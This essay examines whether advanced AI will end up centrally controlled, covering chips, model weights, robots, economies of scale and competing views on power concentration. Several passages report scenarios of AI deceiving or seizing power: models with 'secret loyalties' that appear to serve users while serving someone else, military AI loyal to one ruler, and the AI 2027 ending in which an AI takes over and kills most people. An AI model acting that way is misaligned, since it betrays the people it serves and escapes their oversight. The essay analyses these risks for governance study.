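# Will advanced AI be centrally controlled? Chips, intellectual property and robots as bottlenecks

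## What centralised control means and what advanced AI is built from

Central control of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that a few firms or governments decide what the most capable AI systems do, and for whom. Economists disagree about whether advanced AI tends towards that outcome, as do researchers in AI governance, who study how societies might steer the technology. The dispute starts from the cost of the equipment. Developers train advanced AI on specialised chips in large data centres, using engineering knowledge that they guard. AI that does physical work also needs robots, and factories to build them. Anyone who controls a scarce input may be able to set terms for everyone else.

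Suppose that AI and robots come to do most work, from bookkeeping to nursing to growing food. A household might own a machine that does its share of that work, and a town might run one for its residents as a public utility. A country of five million people might have its own or buy the service from two or three foreign suppliers, much as it buys airliners. Buying might be comfortable for years. The worry is that supplier and customer could then fall out, leaving the customer with no other way to get its food grown.

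### Power, and three things that can be concentrated

An actor can depend on a supplier without being controlled by it, so "power" needs a definition. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define it as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", adapting the idea from the sociologist Max Weber. They use the definition for an extreme case, in which a small group permanently disempowers most people, but it also applies to ordinary cases. The clause about resistance is the most important part. A town whose rented AI has followed orders all year has learned little about its own power, because nobody has resisted yet.

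People also mean different things when they call AI "concentrated". Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates three meanings. Concentrated development means that few actors create the leading models, which could be measured by their share of revenue, research breakthroughs or compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI). Concentrated provision means that few actors host the models and sell access to them. Concentrated control means that few actors decide what AI systems do. Control could range from a single president directing every major system to billions of users each setting their own tasks.

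Two firms could train every leading model and license the models to five hundred hosting companies around the world, whose customers choose what the AI works on. Development would then be highly concentrated, while provision and control would be widely spread. Two observers could disagree about whether AI is in few hands or many and both be right, because one means development and the other means provision or control.

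A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the three form a chain, since whoever makes or hosts the models can cut everyone else off. Barnett replied that contracts, law and the need for customers can bind a host, much as they bind a bank that holds other people's accounts. They disagree partly because they mean different things by control. Barnett means directing the AI from day to day, while the commenter means being able to win a conflict, which is closer to power as Stead and Hobbs define it.

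### The chain of inputs

Advanced AI that can also act in the physical world draws on nine inputs, each of which leans on earlier ones.

1. Chip-making tools deposit, pattern and etch the microscopic layers of a chip on a disc of silicon.
2. A fab, which is a factory that makes computer chips, takes the silicon through hundreds of steps with those tools until it carries working circuits.
3. AI chips, processors built for AI calculations such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, do the enormous number of multiplications that training and running a model require.
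4. Data centres house the chips, connect them, cool them and supply them with electrical power, so that thousands of chips can work as one machine.
5. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers again and again until its outputs come close to what the developers want.
6. Model weights are the numbers that training leaves behind, and whoever has them and enough chips can run the model.
7. Inference is the running of a trained model, in which a request goes in and an answer or an action comes out.
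8. Robots turn the model's decisions into physical work, with motors, sensors and grippers.
9. Factories build the robots, along with the parts and machines that the earlier links need.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, uses an example from the days of GPT-4 to trace part of this chain back from the user. ChatGPT is an application that relies on a model, GPT-4. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, stores the model and needs processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes. Every step also requires know-how, such as chip designs, manufacturing recipes and training methods. Patents, copyright and secrecy protect much of it.

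A link is a bottleneck if people need it, cannot easily replace it and can get it from only a few suppliers. Robots need screws, but so many firms make them that nobody can control robots by controlling the supply of screws.

Model weights differ from the other inputs to advanced AI because they are a file, which can be copied in the time it takes to download, whereas copying a fab takes years. If the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) keeps its weights secret, customers must use that developer or a host it has licensed. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, a town needs only chips, electricity and someone who knows how to run the model. It may still have to buy the chips from the same few firms as everyone else.

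### Why small plants tend to cost more

How far down the supply chain a household or a town can go depends a good deal on how costs change as the scale of production shrinks. A fixed cost is one that a producer pays however much it makes, and the marginal cost is what it pays to make one more. Training is a fixed cost because the developer pays it once, whether the model then answers one question or a billion. The marginal cost is the chip time and electricity for one more answer.

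If marginal cost is constant, average cost is the fixed cost divided by the number of units, plus the marginal cost. For example, if a model cost $1 billion to train and 0.1 cents per answer to run, a developer that sold ten million answers would have to charge just over $100 for each to break even, while one that sold a trillion could charge 0.2 cents. Spreading a fixed cost over more units is one source of economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit as a plant or firm grows. A town that downloads somebody else's weights pays only for inference, but this includes the fixed cost of buying the machines.

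Physical plant has another source of economies of scale, for which engineers have a rule of thumb, the "six-tenths rule". The cost of building a plant rises roughly as its capacity to the power 0.6:

C = C₀ × (X / X₀)^0.6

Here C₀ and X₀ are the cost and capacity of an existing plant, and C and X are those of the plant being priced. The capital cost per unit of capacity, C/X, varies as X to the power −0.4. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) uses the general form of this relation, with an exponent of a − 1, which Haldi and Whitcombe derived from industry data; a is often close to 0.6. When a is 0.6, a plant with a tenth of the capacity costs about a quarter as much to build, and each unit of capacity costs about two and a half times as much.

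The result is sensitive to the exponent. Lecture notes from Seoul National University put it between 0.5 and 0.85 for process plants, with 0.6 as the average, and give the accuracy of such estimates as 25 to 50%. The table applies this range of exponents to progressively smaller plants.

| Exponent | Capital cost per unit at 1/10 the size | At 1/100 the size | At 1/1,000 the size |
|---|---|---|---|
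| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.85 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |

A miniature plant looks hopeless at the low end of the range, but at the high end a buyer who valued independence might pay the extra cost.

The exponent is near 0.6 largely because of geometry. Jones, a Dow Chemical author, explains this with paper cups in *Why Big Always Wins*. A cup folded from a square of paper 8.5 inches wide holds about 14.4 cubic inches, while one folded from a square half as wide holds about 1.8, an eighth as much. Matching the large cup takes eight small ones, with twice the paper and eight times the folding. Surface area grows as volume to the power two-thirds, and the surface area of a tank or pipe determines how much metal one has to buy.

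Plants that aren't mainly tanks and pipes may not scale this way. *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering* (2019), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), treats a plant's exponent as the average of its components' exponents, weighted by their share of the cost. If doubling the output means buying twice as many identical machines, the exponent for that part of the plant is close to 1, and building bigger saves little. Consistent with this, the Seoul notes give exponents of 0.8 to 0.9 for gas compression plants, which are full of machinery. So we can't use the rule to predict how the cost of a chip factory, or fab, grows with its output. That depends on whether a fab is more like a refinery or a hall of machines, and on whether even the smallest fab needs some minimum set of machines.

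In *Capital Cost Scaling Methodology*, guidance for a US government energy laboratory, Zoelle and Kuehn (2019) tell users to apply the rule only between plants with technologies as similar as possible. They also warn that equipment prices can jump at certain sizes and that large differences in size call for care. Shrinking an industrial plant to fit a garage goes against all of this advice, so the right-hand column of the table is best read as an illustration.

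There are also outright exceptions. For American coal-fired units built between 1960 and 1980, *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cites estimates of the exponent on cost per unit of capacity, which is −0.4 under the six-tenths rule. The estimates ranged from −0.454 to +0.199, depending on the type of unit and the statistical model. A positive value means that larger units cost more per unit of capacity. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026), the pursuit of ever-larger reactors often added complexity and made cost escalation worse. The Alliance is an advocacy body, but it concedes that South Korea and China brought costs down with large reactors by building standard designs in series.

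The alternative way to cut costs is to build many copies of the same thing. Under Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft costs, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage, commonly 20%, each time cumulative production doubles. The savings depend on how many copies manufacturers have made so far, so small plants can benefit if a great many are built. *Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013) argues that in infrastructure industries such as electricity generation, the capital savings from building many units generally match those from building larger ones.

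In *The economics of numbering up a chemical process enterprise* (2019), Weber and Snowden-Swan estimated the cost of a small plant that turns sewage sludge and manure into ten barrels of oil a day. They scaled the equipment costs down using an exponent of about 0.6 and arrived at roughly $1.66 million for the first copy. The 1,500th copy would cost about $550,000 if each doubling of experience saved 10%, and about $160,000 if it saved 20%. A single plant with the capacity of all 1,500 would still be cheaper, at about $90,000 for every ten barrels a day, if the same exponent held over the whole range. In this example, building many copies recovers most of the cost disadvantage of small plants, but nearly all of it only at the faster learning rate. Weber and Snowden-Swan call their cost figures plausible but highly uncertain, partly because they scaled the equipment down so far.

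Jones doubts that many small machines can outcompete a few large ones at holding and moving material, because nothing stops a mass producer from making each copy a little larger. A mining truck hauls 350 cubic yards and a pickup about two and three-quarters, so a mine would need well over a hundred pickups to replace one big truck, which mine operators do not choose to do. But part of the big truck's advantage is that it needs only one driver. Advanced AI is supposed to supply cheap automation, which Dahlgren and colleagues contend can remove the main operating advantage of large power-generating units, their lower labour cost.

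Even if many small plants prove cheaper than a few large ones, control may be less dispersed than one would hope. A household that owns a small mass-produced plant still depends on its manufacturer, whose factory may be very large. Some systems also combine savings from mass production with savings from size. *Solid Oxide Electrolysis Cells* (2025), on machines that use electricity to make hydrogen, predicts that the cells will get cheaper as more are made, while the equipment around them will get cheaper mainly by being built larger. That equipment can make up 85% of the system's cost.

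### Three views and six assumptions

Writers on the future of AI draw different conclusions from this chain. Some expect control to be concentrated, because the costly links have few owners, who can use them to extend their lead. Others expect the capabilities to spread as rivals learn to copy them and costs fall. Another group thinks ownership and law, rather than cost or copying, will determine who directs AI, whoever builds it.

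The writers differ in their assumptions about what a chip factory costs and whether anyone could make useful chips on a small scale, which would remove the most obvious bottleneck. They also differ on how quickly followers catch up with the leading models, for instance by distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Ownership of the computers that run AI is a separate issue, because a town with free model weights but no chips still depends on someone else's hardware. Patents, trade secrets and copyright might keep the know-how in few hands, or might fail to contain it. The writers also disagree about whether robots, and the making of robots, can come down to the scale of a home. A household that can run a model but cannot build or repair a robot would have help with clerical work but not with physical work.

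The remaining assumption is about the speed of growth. AI that does AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, in which each advance speeds up the next. Robots that build robots and factories might similarly set off an industrial explosion. In either case, a lead of a few months could grow into lasting dominance. If growth is slower, followers have time to catch up, and courts and legislatures have time to act.

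## The case that control will end up in few hands

Several writers expect control of AI to become concentrated, for somewhat different reasons. The reasons are stronger together than apart, and they come to six premises:

1. What AI can do, and how much work it can do, depends on compute.
2. Compute stays scarce, because chip factories cost so much that few firms can build them.
3. The leading developers stay ahead of those who follow.
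4. Developers and chipmakers can keep their know-how secret or own it in law.
5. Physical production needs a lot of capital, so only a few can afford the robots and factories.
6. Once AI and robots can replace human labour, most people lose their bargaining power.

If all six hold, a few owners decide what advanced AI does, and nobody else can make them decide otherwise.

The case depends mostly on compute being scarce and on AI being able to replace human labour. Scarce compute keeps the number of owners small even if know-how leaks and followers catch up, because a rival who downloads the best model in the world can still run only as many copies as it has chips for. If AI can also replace human labour, those owners can ignore everyone else. Neither condition is enough by itself. A firm that owned every AI chip but still needed millions of drivers, nurses and soldiers would have to keep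 them willing to work. If labour had lost its value but every town had plenty of chips, a town could set its own AI to work and bargain with what it produced.

The other premises strengthen the case. A lasting lead could leave one owner in control instead of a few, and secrecy or legal rights help a leader keep its lead. The high cost of factories provides a fallback argument. If chips became cheap, whoever owned the robots and factories could still set terms for people who needed physical goods such as food. This part of the case is the least developed, and it depends on economies of scale, which vary a good deal from one kind of factory to another.

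Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration strictly. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, the group must severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that overcharged for AI for twenty years would fall well short of this definition. Some of the arguments for concentration support only an outcome like that, while others support extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it.

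### Bigger models and fewer sellers

In his blog post *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the simplest argument from compute. He recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers instead of the giant machines of firms such as IBM, and whose movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak thinks AI is going the other way. Under scaling laws, models improve predictably as developers use more compute and data, which favours ever larger data centres. The few who can afford such systems might then capture all the economic value. He worries that power concentrated in a few entities, or in the AI itself, could be the "default path".

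Barak uses "default" to mean what happens if nobody intervenes. He fully accepts the scaling laws, and with them the premise about compute, but disagrees with those who conclude that the social outcome is inevitable, because he thinks people, institutions and legislators can give up some efficiency to keep their autonomy.

Expensive models alone do not mean few sellers, since airliners are expensive too and there are many airlines. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) give further reasons to expect few sellers, starting with developers' costs. A developer benefits from economies of scale, because it can spread the cost of training over many answers. It also benefits from economies of scope, which are the savings from using one model in many trades. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, and adapting it to each costs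 far less than training it did. A firm that already has a general model can therefore enter a new trade cheaply, while a newcomer has to pay for a model first.

Advantages in chips, engineers and data reinforce one another. Skilled engineers prefer employers with plenty of compute and other skilled engineers, so a newcomer has to pay more to hire them away from the leaders. Good engineers also get more out of each chip, which reduces the leaders' largest expense. Large technology companies hold emails, videos and search records that others cannot train on, and many publishers now block the programs that collect text from the web.

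The cost of staying at the frontier rises with each generation of models. Suppose customers together pay $60 billion a year more than the models cost to run, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to keep up. The market can support six developers. If keeping up comes to cost $30 billion and the market stays the same size, it can support two. If the cost keeps rising, eventually only one can survive, which economists call a natural monopoly. But if the $60 billion also triples, to $180 billion, the market can support six again. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will rise faster, and this is the largest gap in the argument from cost.

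On their account, fierce competition in the meantime is little reassurance. When rival models are close substitutes, developers undercut one another until prices barely cover the cost of running them. Customers benefit for a while, but no developer earns back the cost of training. Many digital platforms went through such a period in the early 2000s. The hope of monopoly profits attracted many entrants, and years of losses followed before a shake-out left one or a few survivors, which began to earn those profits.

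Network effects helped platforms but are weak in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Data from users can improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of quality. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if extra data soon stops helping much. Established services can still benefit from inertia, because people tend to stay with the one they know.

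AI has a feedback loop that platforms lacked. Economies of scale can protect a lead, but this loop could widen it. A developer with better models in-house can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model sooner. If further progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader pulls further ahead with each round. In the extreme case, a model that can improve itself without human help sets off an intelligence explosion, and the leader becomes a monopolist.

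Their analysis ends with vertical integration, in which one firm controls several links of the supply chain. A cloud company that owns a model developer, or has an exclusive contract with one, can deny rival developers computing power and build its own model into office software that people already use. Korinek and Vipra grant that integration can lower prices, because separate firms no longer each add a mark-up. But customers may have less choice than they appear to. Marciniak (2026) points out in a literature review, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, that several competing models may all run on the same company's cloud or chips.

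Marciniak also says that market power is most likely to start resembling government when a service is important to people's economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review of them. A town would meet all four conditions if it rented the AI running its clinics and waterworks from the only available host, and the host could change the terms without explanation or appeal. It probably would not meet them all if it had three hosts to choose from.

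Korinek and Vipra identify forces that could narrow the market, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will narrow. They also had to revise their market analysis. Their first draft, in September 2023, described one clear leader, OpenAI. By November 2024 they were describing fierce competition among developers with similar models, several of which anyone could download, and some small enough for laptops and phones. They wrote that there would be little reason for concern if competition stayed that fierce.

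They also suggest that if models became dangerous enough, governments might have to restrict open release for safety and accept less competition. A few firms would then control AI because the law kept others out.

### When most people's work is no longer needed

A monopolist whose customers earn wages, vote and can strike is still far from controlling them. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for people choosing careers, explains how AI could change that. Anyone running a large project has had to persuade many people that it was good, or at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With AI workers, a small group could carry out a large project without having to persuade so many people.

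In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the profile, Hadshar said AI would change what money can buy. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people who have the right skills and are willing to do it. The supply of people grows slowly, and organisations stop getting more efficient beyond a certain size. These limits don't apply to AI, whose owner can pay for more compute and run more copies. She allows that a shortage of compute would slow this change, but it would also favour whoever already had the chips, since everyone else would have to wait.

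Her argument depends on unequal access. If AI let everyone do far more, she says, there might be no concentration to worry about. She expects the rich to have more compute and to turn money into AI labour more efficiently. She also expects the best models to stay inside companies and governments, as some already do.

Everyone else would lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold their labour. That power has been very hard to take away, because the authorities can lock a worker up but cannot confiscate her ability to work. Hadshar calls labour a "nonseizable" good for this reason. An employer would lose nothing from a strike by people whose jobs AI does better and more cheaply.

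Governments might no longer need their citizens as they do now. A healthy and contented population works more and pays more tax, so a government has selfish reasons to look after it. If nearly all revenue came from AI companies, those reasons would disappear. In some economies that depend on oil, the state already neglects or exploits people whose work it does not need, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

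Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, in which case other established democracies might cope with AI money too. Another is that oil makes up a much smaller share of revenue in Norway than in the Gulf states. If so, Norway's example gives little reassurance, because Hadshar expects all revenue to eventually come from AI. She does not claim to know which explanation is right.

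Hadshar does not expect governments to let their people go hungry. She thinks wealthy countries would probably redistribute some of the gains, though perhaps not to poor countries. But she worries that people living on payments depend on the goodwill of whoever pays. Her interviewer objected that pensioners and the unemployed keep their votes without contributing any labour. The objection is a good one, but pensioners live among millions of workers who still have influence through their taxes and strikes, and no democracy has yet had to manage without such workers. Hadshar does not expect countries such as the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines that elections continue, but AI systems biased towards technology companies help to choose the candidates. The candidates compete over handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

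The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also thinks the end of mutual dependence could break democratic institutions. Owners and workers have needed each other throughout history. Once AI and robots do the work, elites have no selfish reason to pay for public schools or support a universal basic income. He adds that people who cannot compete with AI may stop investing in skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. Human productivity would then fall, and AI would replace people sooner.

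Carvalho also describes how AI companies could absorb much of the economy if advanced AI continues to need large investments and proprietary knowledge. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt the companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy into energy, logistics and other industries, and then become partners of the security services. Eventually they can cut off a whole country from AI it cannot do without, which he compares to a national strike.

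Carvalho notes that only this takeover of industry depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leaders. The loss of mutual dependence and the decline of skills could happen even if followers caught up cheaply. If he is right, the spread of AI would not by itself protect most people. But people with cheap AI and robots of their own would also depend less on elites. They would end up powerless only if something else they needed stayed in few hands, such as land, energy or, most likely, chips. Carvalho calls the whole scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely catastrophe, and accepts that AI may turn out much like earlier waves of automation.

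### Forces that push the other way

Hadshar lists reasons why power might stay dispersed, many of which concern the leaders' advantage. AI might reach a ceiling in important abilities such as persuasion or AI research. The feedback from automating research might be weak, or might fade and let laggards catch up. Competition might keep giving consumers better models, which could even out differences in ability between people. Developers might shift their spending from training to inference, which could bring many more companies to the frontier.

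These possibilities mainly weaken the case that a single firm will dominate. A shift to inference would make chips more important to whoever runs a model, so it would help a new developer with access to chips but do little for a town without them.

Other items on the list concern bargaining power. Voters, journalists and people who are powerful today would fight to keep their influence, and ordinary regulation might redistribute the gains and prevent the worst abuses. AI could make governments more transparent and make it easier to consult citizens directly. People who feared that AI might not reliably do what its owners wanted would deploy less of it, and anyone planning to seize power would have to worry that it might turn on them. If AI takes over office work first, people who can do manual work may also be scarce and well paid for a time, before their labour loses value. In the 80,000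 Hours interview, Hadshar suggests that workers could use this temporary leverage to strengthen institutions.

Almost everyone, including most of today's elites, would oppose such a concentration of power, but Hadshar gives three reasons they might not stop it. Events may move too fast for institutions to respond. People may not be able to tell what is happening, either because it is confusing or because someone is deliberately confusing them. Owners of AI might also be rich enough to buy off their opponents. Hadshar would expect institutions to respond in time if change came at the pace people are used to, but she doesn't find that pace plausible. Much of her disagreement with more relaxed observers is about how fast change will come.

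### Several firms, one firm or one state

"Few hands" could mean several different things, and they do not all need the same premises.

| Outcome | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms (an oligopoly) | Scarce compute; replaceable labour too, if the firms are to control people as well as prices | A lasting lead for any one firm |
| One dominant firm | The same, plus a lead that lasts or grows, know-how that rivals cannot copy, and a government that does not intervene | Ownership of every factory |
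| One state dominating its own people | Replaceable labour, especially soldiers and officials, and failing checks on the government | Any gap between AI firms |
| One state dominating other states | A national lead in AI and production that others can neither copy nor buy | A single leading firm |

An oligopoly requires the least to come about, but it also gives its members the least control. As long as the firms compete, dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. Control becomes concentrated if the firms act together. Hadshar accepts that this could happen even when developers are about equally advanced, with control held by a group of executives or officials, or by the central committee of an international project.

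A single firm could dominate only if almost everything went its way. Korinek and Vipra suggest this could happen if the market can support only one developer, or if a feedback loop puts the leader too far ahead to catch. Such a firm might keep control even of AI it had sold to others. Hadshar describes "secret loyalties", in which a developer trains models to appear to serve their users while secretly serving someone else. A government buying from the only advanced supplier might have no tool good enough to check the product except another from the same supplier. Hadshar admits that auditors may find secret loyalties easy to detect, though she isn't confident that they will.

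A state could dominate its own citizens even if many firms competed to supply it with AI. In one of Hadshar's examples, a head of state has military and government AI trained to be loyal to him personally rather than to the law. This could happen without an intelligence explosion or one company pulling ahead of the others. Cheap chips and open-weight models would not prevent it, because citizens with their own AI still could not defeat an army. Dominating other countries is much harder, since they have their own armies and industries. It would probably require one country's economy to outgrow the rest.

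Past rulers have also had trouble staying in power. They needed generals, officials and police who could turn against them, they had foreign rivals, and eventually they died. Stead and Hobbs explain how AI could weaken each of these checks. Loyal AI systems could replace the ruling coalition, a growing lead in AI could hold off rivals, and AI could preserve a leader's values after death. These changes could turn a temporary concentration of power into the extreme kind they define. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that any such regime would last forever, but thinks that ten or a hundred years would be bad enough.

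## The case that capabilities will spread

Writers who expect AI to spread look at what happens to a capability after somebody has achieved it. The leader pays for the discovery, and over the following years other people get the same thing for less. Their case also comes down to a set of premises:

1. A given capability gets cheaper every year.
2. Software costs almost nothing to copy.
3. Rival developers and open-weight releases push prices down towards cost.
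4. Several states will pay for a supply of their own.
5. General-purpose machines end up small and personal.

If these hold, a town that can't afford this year's best AI will soon be able to afford one equally good, either by buying it from a supplier it can replace or by running it on its own machine.

The price of a fixed ability, such as translating a contract or planning a bus timetable, falls because chips do more calculations per dollar, developers find methods that need fewer calculations, and distillation transfers abilities from large models to small ones. The best model on the market may still become more expensive, so the first premise is compatible with Korinek and Vipra's point that the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

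Copying matters because nobody has to pay for the same training twice. In the earlier example, a developer had to recover $1 billion in training costs from answers that cost 0.1 cents each to run. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that is about as good, any hosting company can sell answers for little more than 0.1 cents, and the developer must come close to that price or lose its customers. Korinek and Vipra think such price wars could end in a shake-out. People would still have the weights they had already downloaded, but a shake-out could stop the supply of new ones, because somebody still has to pay to train the next model.

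A government that fears a dispute with its AI supplier might fund an alternative even at a loss, much as governments keep unprofitable shipyards open. Its neighbours might then have a second supplier too, though most of them would still have to buy chips.

This argument applies mostly to software. AI also needs robots to grow food and nurse the sick, so the argument extends to those tasks only if robots become cheap too, or if workshops can one day build copies of themselves.

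### From mainframes to personal computers, and back

The idea that general-purpose machines end up small comes from the history of computers, which began with a strong case for making them big. In the early 1950s the computer scientist Herb Grosch proposed that computing power rises with the square of a machine's price:

P = k × C²

Here P is the machine's speed, C is its price, and k depends on the technology of the day. Price therefore rises with the square root of speed, so Grosch's law has the same form as the six-tenths rule for industrial plants, with an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.6. A machine that cost twice as much did four times the work, so each calculation cost half as much. A machine with a hundredth of the speed cost a tenth as much, so each calculation cost ten times as much. A university department would have wasted money by buying its own small machine, and it made sense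 for everyone to share a large one.

Kenneth Knight tested Grosch's law against the rental prices and performance of computers from 1951 to 1963. He found that it held for both commercial and scientific work, although a modern reanalysis of his data supports it only for commercial work. He also found that it no longer held for computers from 1963 to 1967. The law was therefore already failing before the first commercial microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, went on sale in 1971. Microprocessors then ended it, and they usually get the credit for overturning it.

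They did so through mass production. Chipmakers were doubling the number of components on a chip every year or two at little extra cost, and they could spread the cost of one design over millions of identical copies. Large computers sold in far smaller numbers. Later, the Intel engineer Fred Pollack observed that a processor's performance grows only with about the square root of its circuitry, while its power consumption grows roughly in proportion to the circuitry. Doubling the circuitry of one processor therefore raises performance by about 41%, whereas adding a second copy can raise it by up to 100% if the work can be split between them. Pollack's rule is about circuitry and Grosch's is about price, so they aren't exact opposites, but the advantage had clearly moved towards small processors.

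Cloud data centres then brought large installations back, for different reasons. They use mass-produced chips, and much of the saving comes from sharing the chips among users. A home computer that is used for one hour a day could serve many households in turn if they shared it. Some jobs, such as training a large model, also need thousands of chips working together.

An economy of scale that seems permanent may hold for only one generation of equipment. An engineer extrapolating from the computers of 1960 would have missed the personal computer, and one extrapolating from the personal computers of 1985 would have missed the cloud. There is no obvious reason to treat either period as the end point.

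AI also differs from the tasks that made personal computers popular. Writing a letter takes little computing, so once a cheap machine could do it, a more expensive one added little. If AI can do almost any job, its owner may always have a use for more of it. And personal computers spread computer ownership without spreading chip manufacturing. Households could afford them because large factories made the parts cheaply.

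The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) asked whether AI would concentrate power as nuclear weapons did or proliferate as smartphones have. Even a technology as widespread as the smartphone can leave control with a few companies, since billions of people own one but depend on a handful of firms for the chips and the operating system.

### Slow adoption and many users

Control might also stay dispersed because change is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, making products with it, and getting people to change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates these stages with large language models, an AI code editor, and individuals using AI to create simple apps.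 A breakthrough can suddenly speed up the first stage without speeding up the other two much.

One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in testing but was no use on the ward. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing on real roads. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative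 AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

If they are right, the developer of the best model can't simply take over medicine or law. Much of the knowledge in those fields is unwritten, each organisation may have to learn through its own trial and error, and privacy rules limit what it can share with an AI company. Slow adoption would also give everyone else more time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the premise that human labour will lose its value. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. People doing that work could withhold it, so they would keep the bargaining power that Hadshar fears they will lose.

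But this has gaps as an argument about power. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate, deeper analysis, so their argument doesn't cover Hadshar's example of a head of state whose military AI is loyal to him personally. A normal technology can also be concentrated in a few hands. The journalist Derek Thompson, describing their view, points out that powerful monopolies are normal too, such as railroads, Standard Oil and AT&T.

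*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That objection is sound. We would see a slow start whether the later years were slow or fast, so the case that change will stay slow has to rest on the reasons for the slowness. Those reasons are strongest where mistakes are dangerous and the law requires testing. They are weaker for AI research itself, which a company can do on its own computers without waiting for other organisations to change.

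### What it would take to keep AI in few hands

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, May 2026) makes one of the stronger recent arguments against restricting open-weight models. It responds to Thompson's suggestion that AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products.

They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping those in few hands has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That effort was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Its core techniques are well known, and by their estimate the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. A government that blocked one company's release would therefore gain little time.

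To gain more, the government would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit even paid access to the capable ones. It might end up deciding which AI research people could publish. Each new technology with both peaceful and harmful uses could bring similar demands. Korinek and Vipra had suggested that safety rules might leave AI to a few firms. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the government would gain lasting power over what everyone else may build. For them this is a serious drawback, because in their earlier essay they had called concentrated power a bigger problem than AI accidents.

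They cite encryption as a precedent. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a permanent way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later executive action undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They prefer resilience to restriction, which means making society better at withstanding attacks from any source. For example, programs that search software for flaws have been freely available for years and have become core tools for defenders. They don't expect this to be painless with AI, since many schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended.

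The contrast with uranium is only partly convincing, because chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor treat export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since people can get them through open-weight models or paid access. That view is reasonable for misuse, which may need only one running copy. But running a country's hospitals takes many copies, and whoever controlled the supply of chips could still limit how many could run.

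### Defence with the second-best AI

Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, defends the spread of AI in *My response to AI 2027*, while granting for the sake of argument that progress will be extremely fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 takes over and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The AI holds power in that ending rather than its owners, but Buterin's objection would apply to any leader far ahead of the rest.

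Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters. He guesses that better air would cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

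He expects cyberdefence to improve in a similar way. If everyone has AI that finds flaws in software, developers can remove the flaws before release. To resist manipulation, people would have loyal AI on their own devices that could check what a more capable persuader told them. In all these cases, defence can work even if the defender's AI is somewhat worse than the attacker's.

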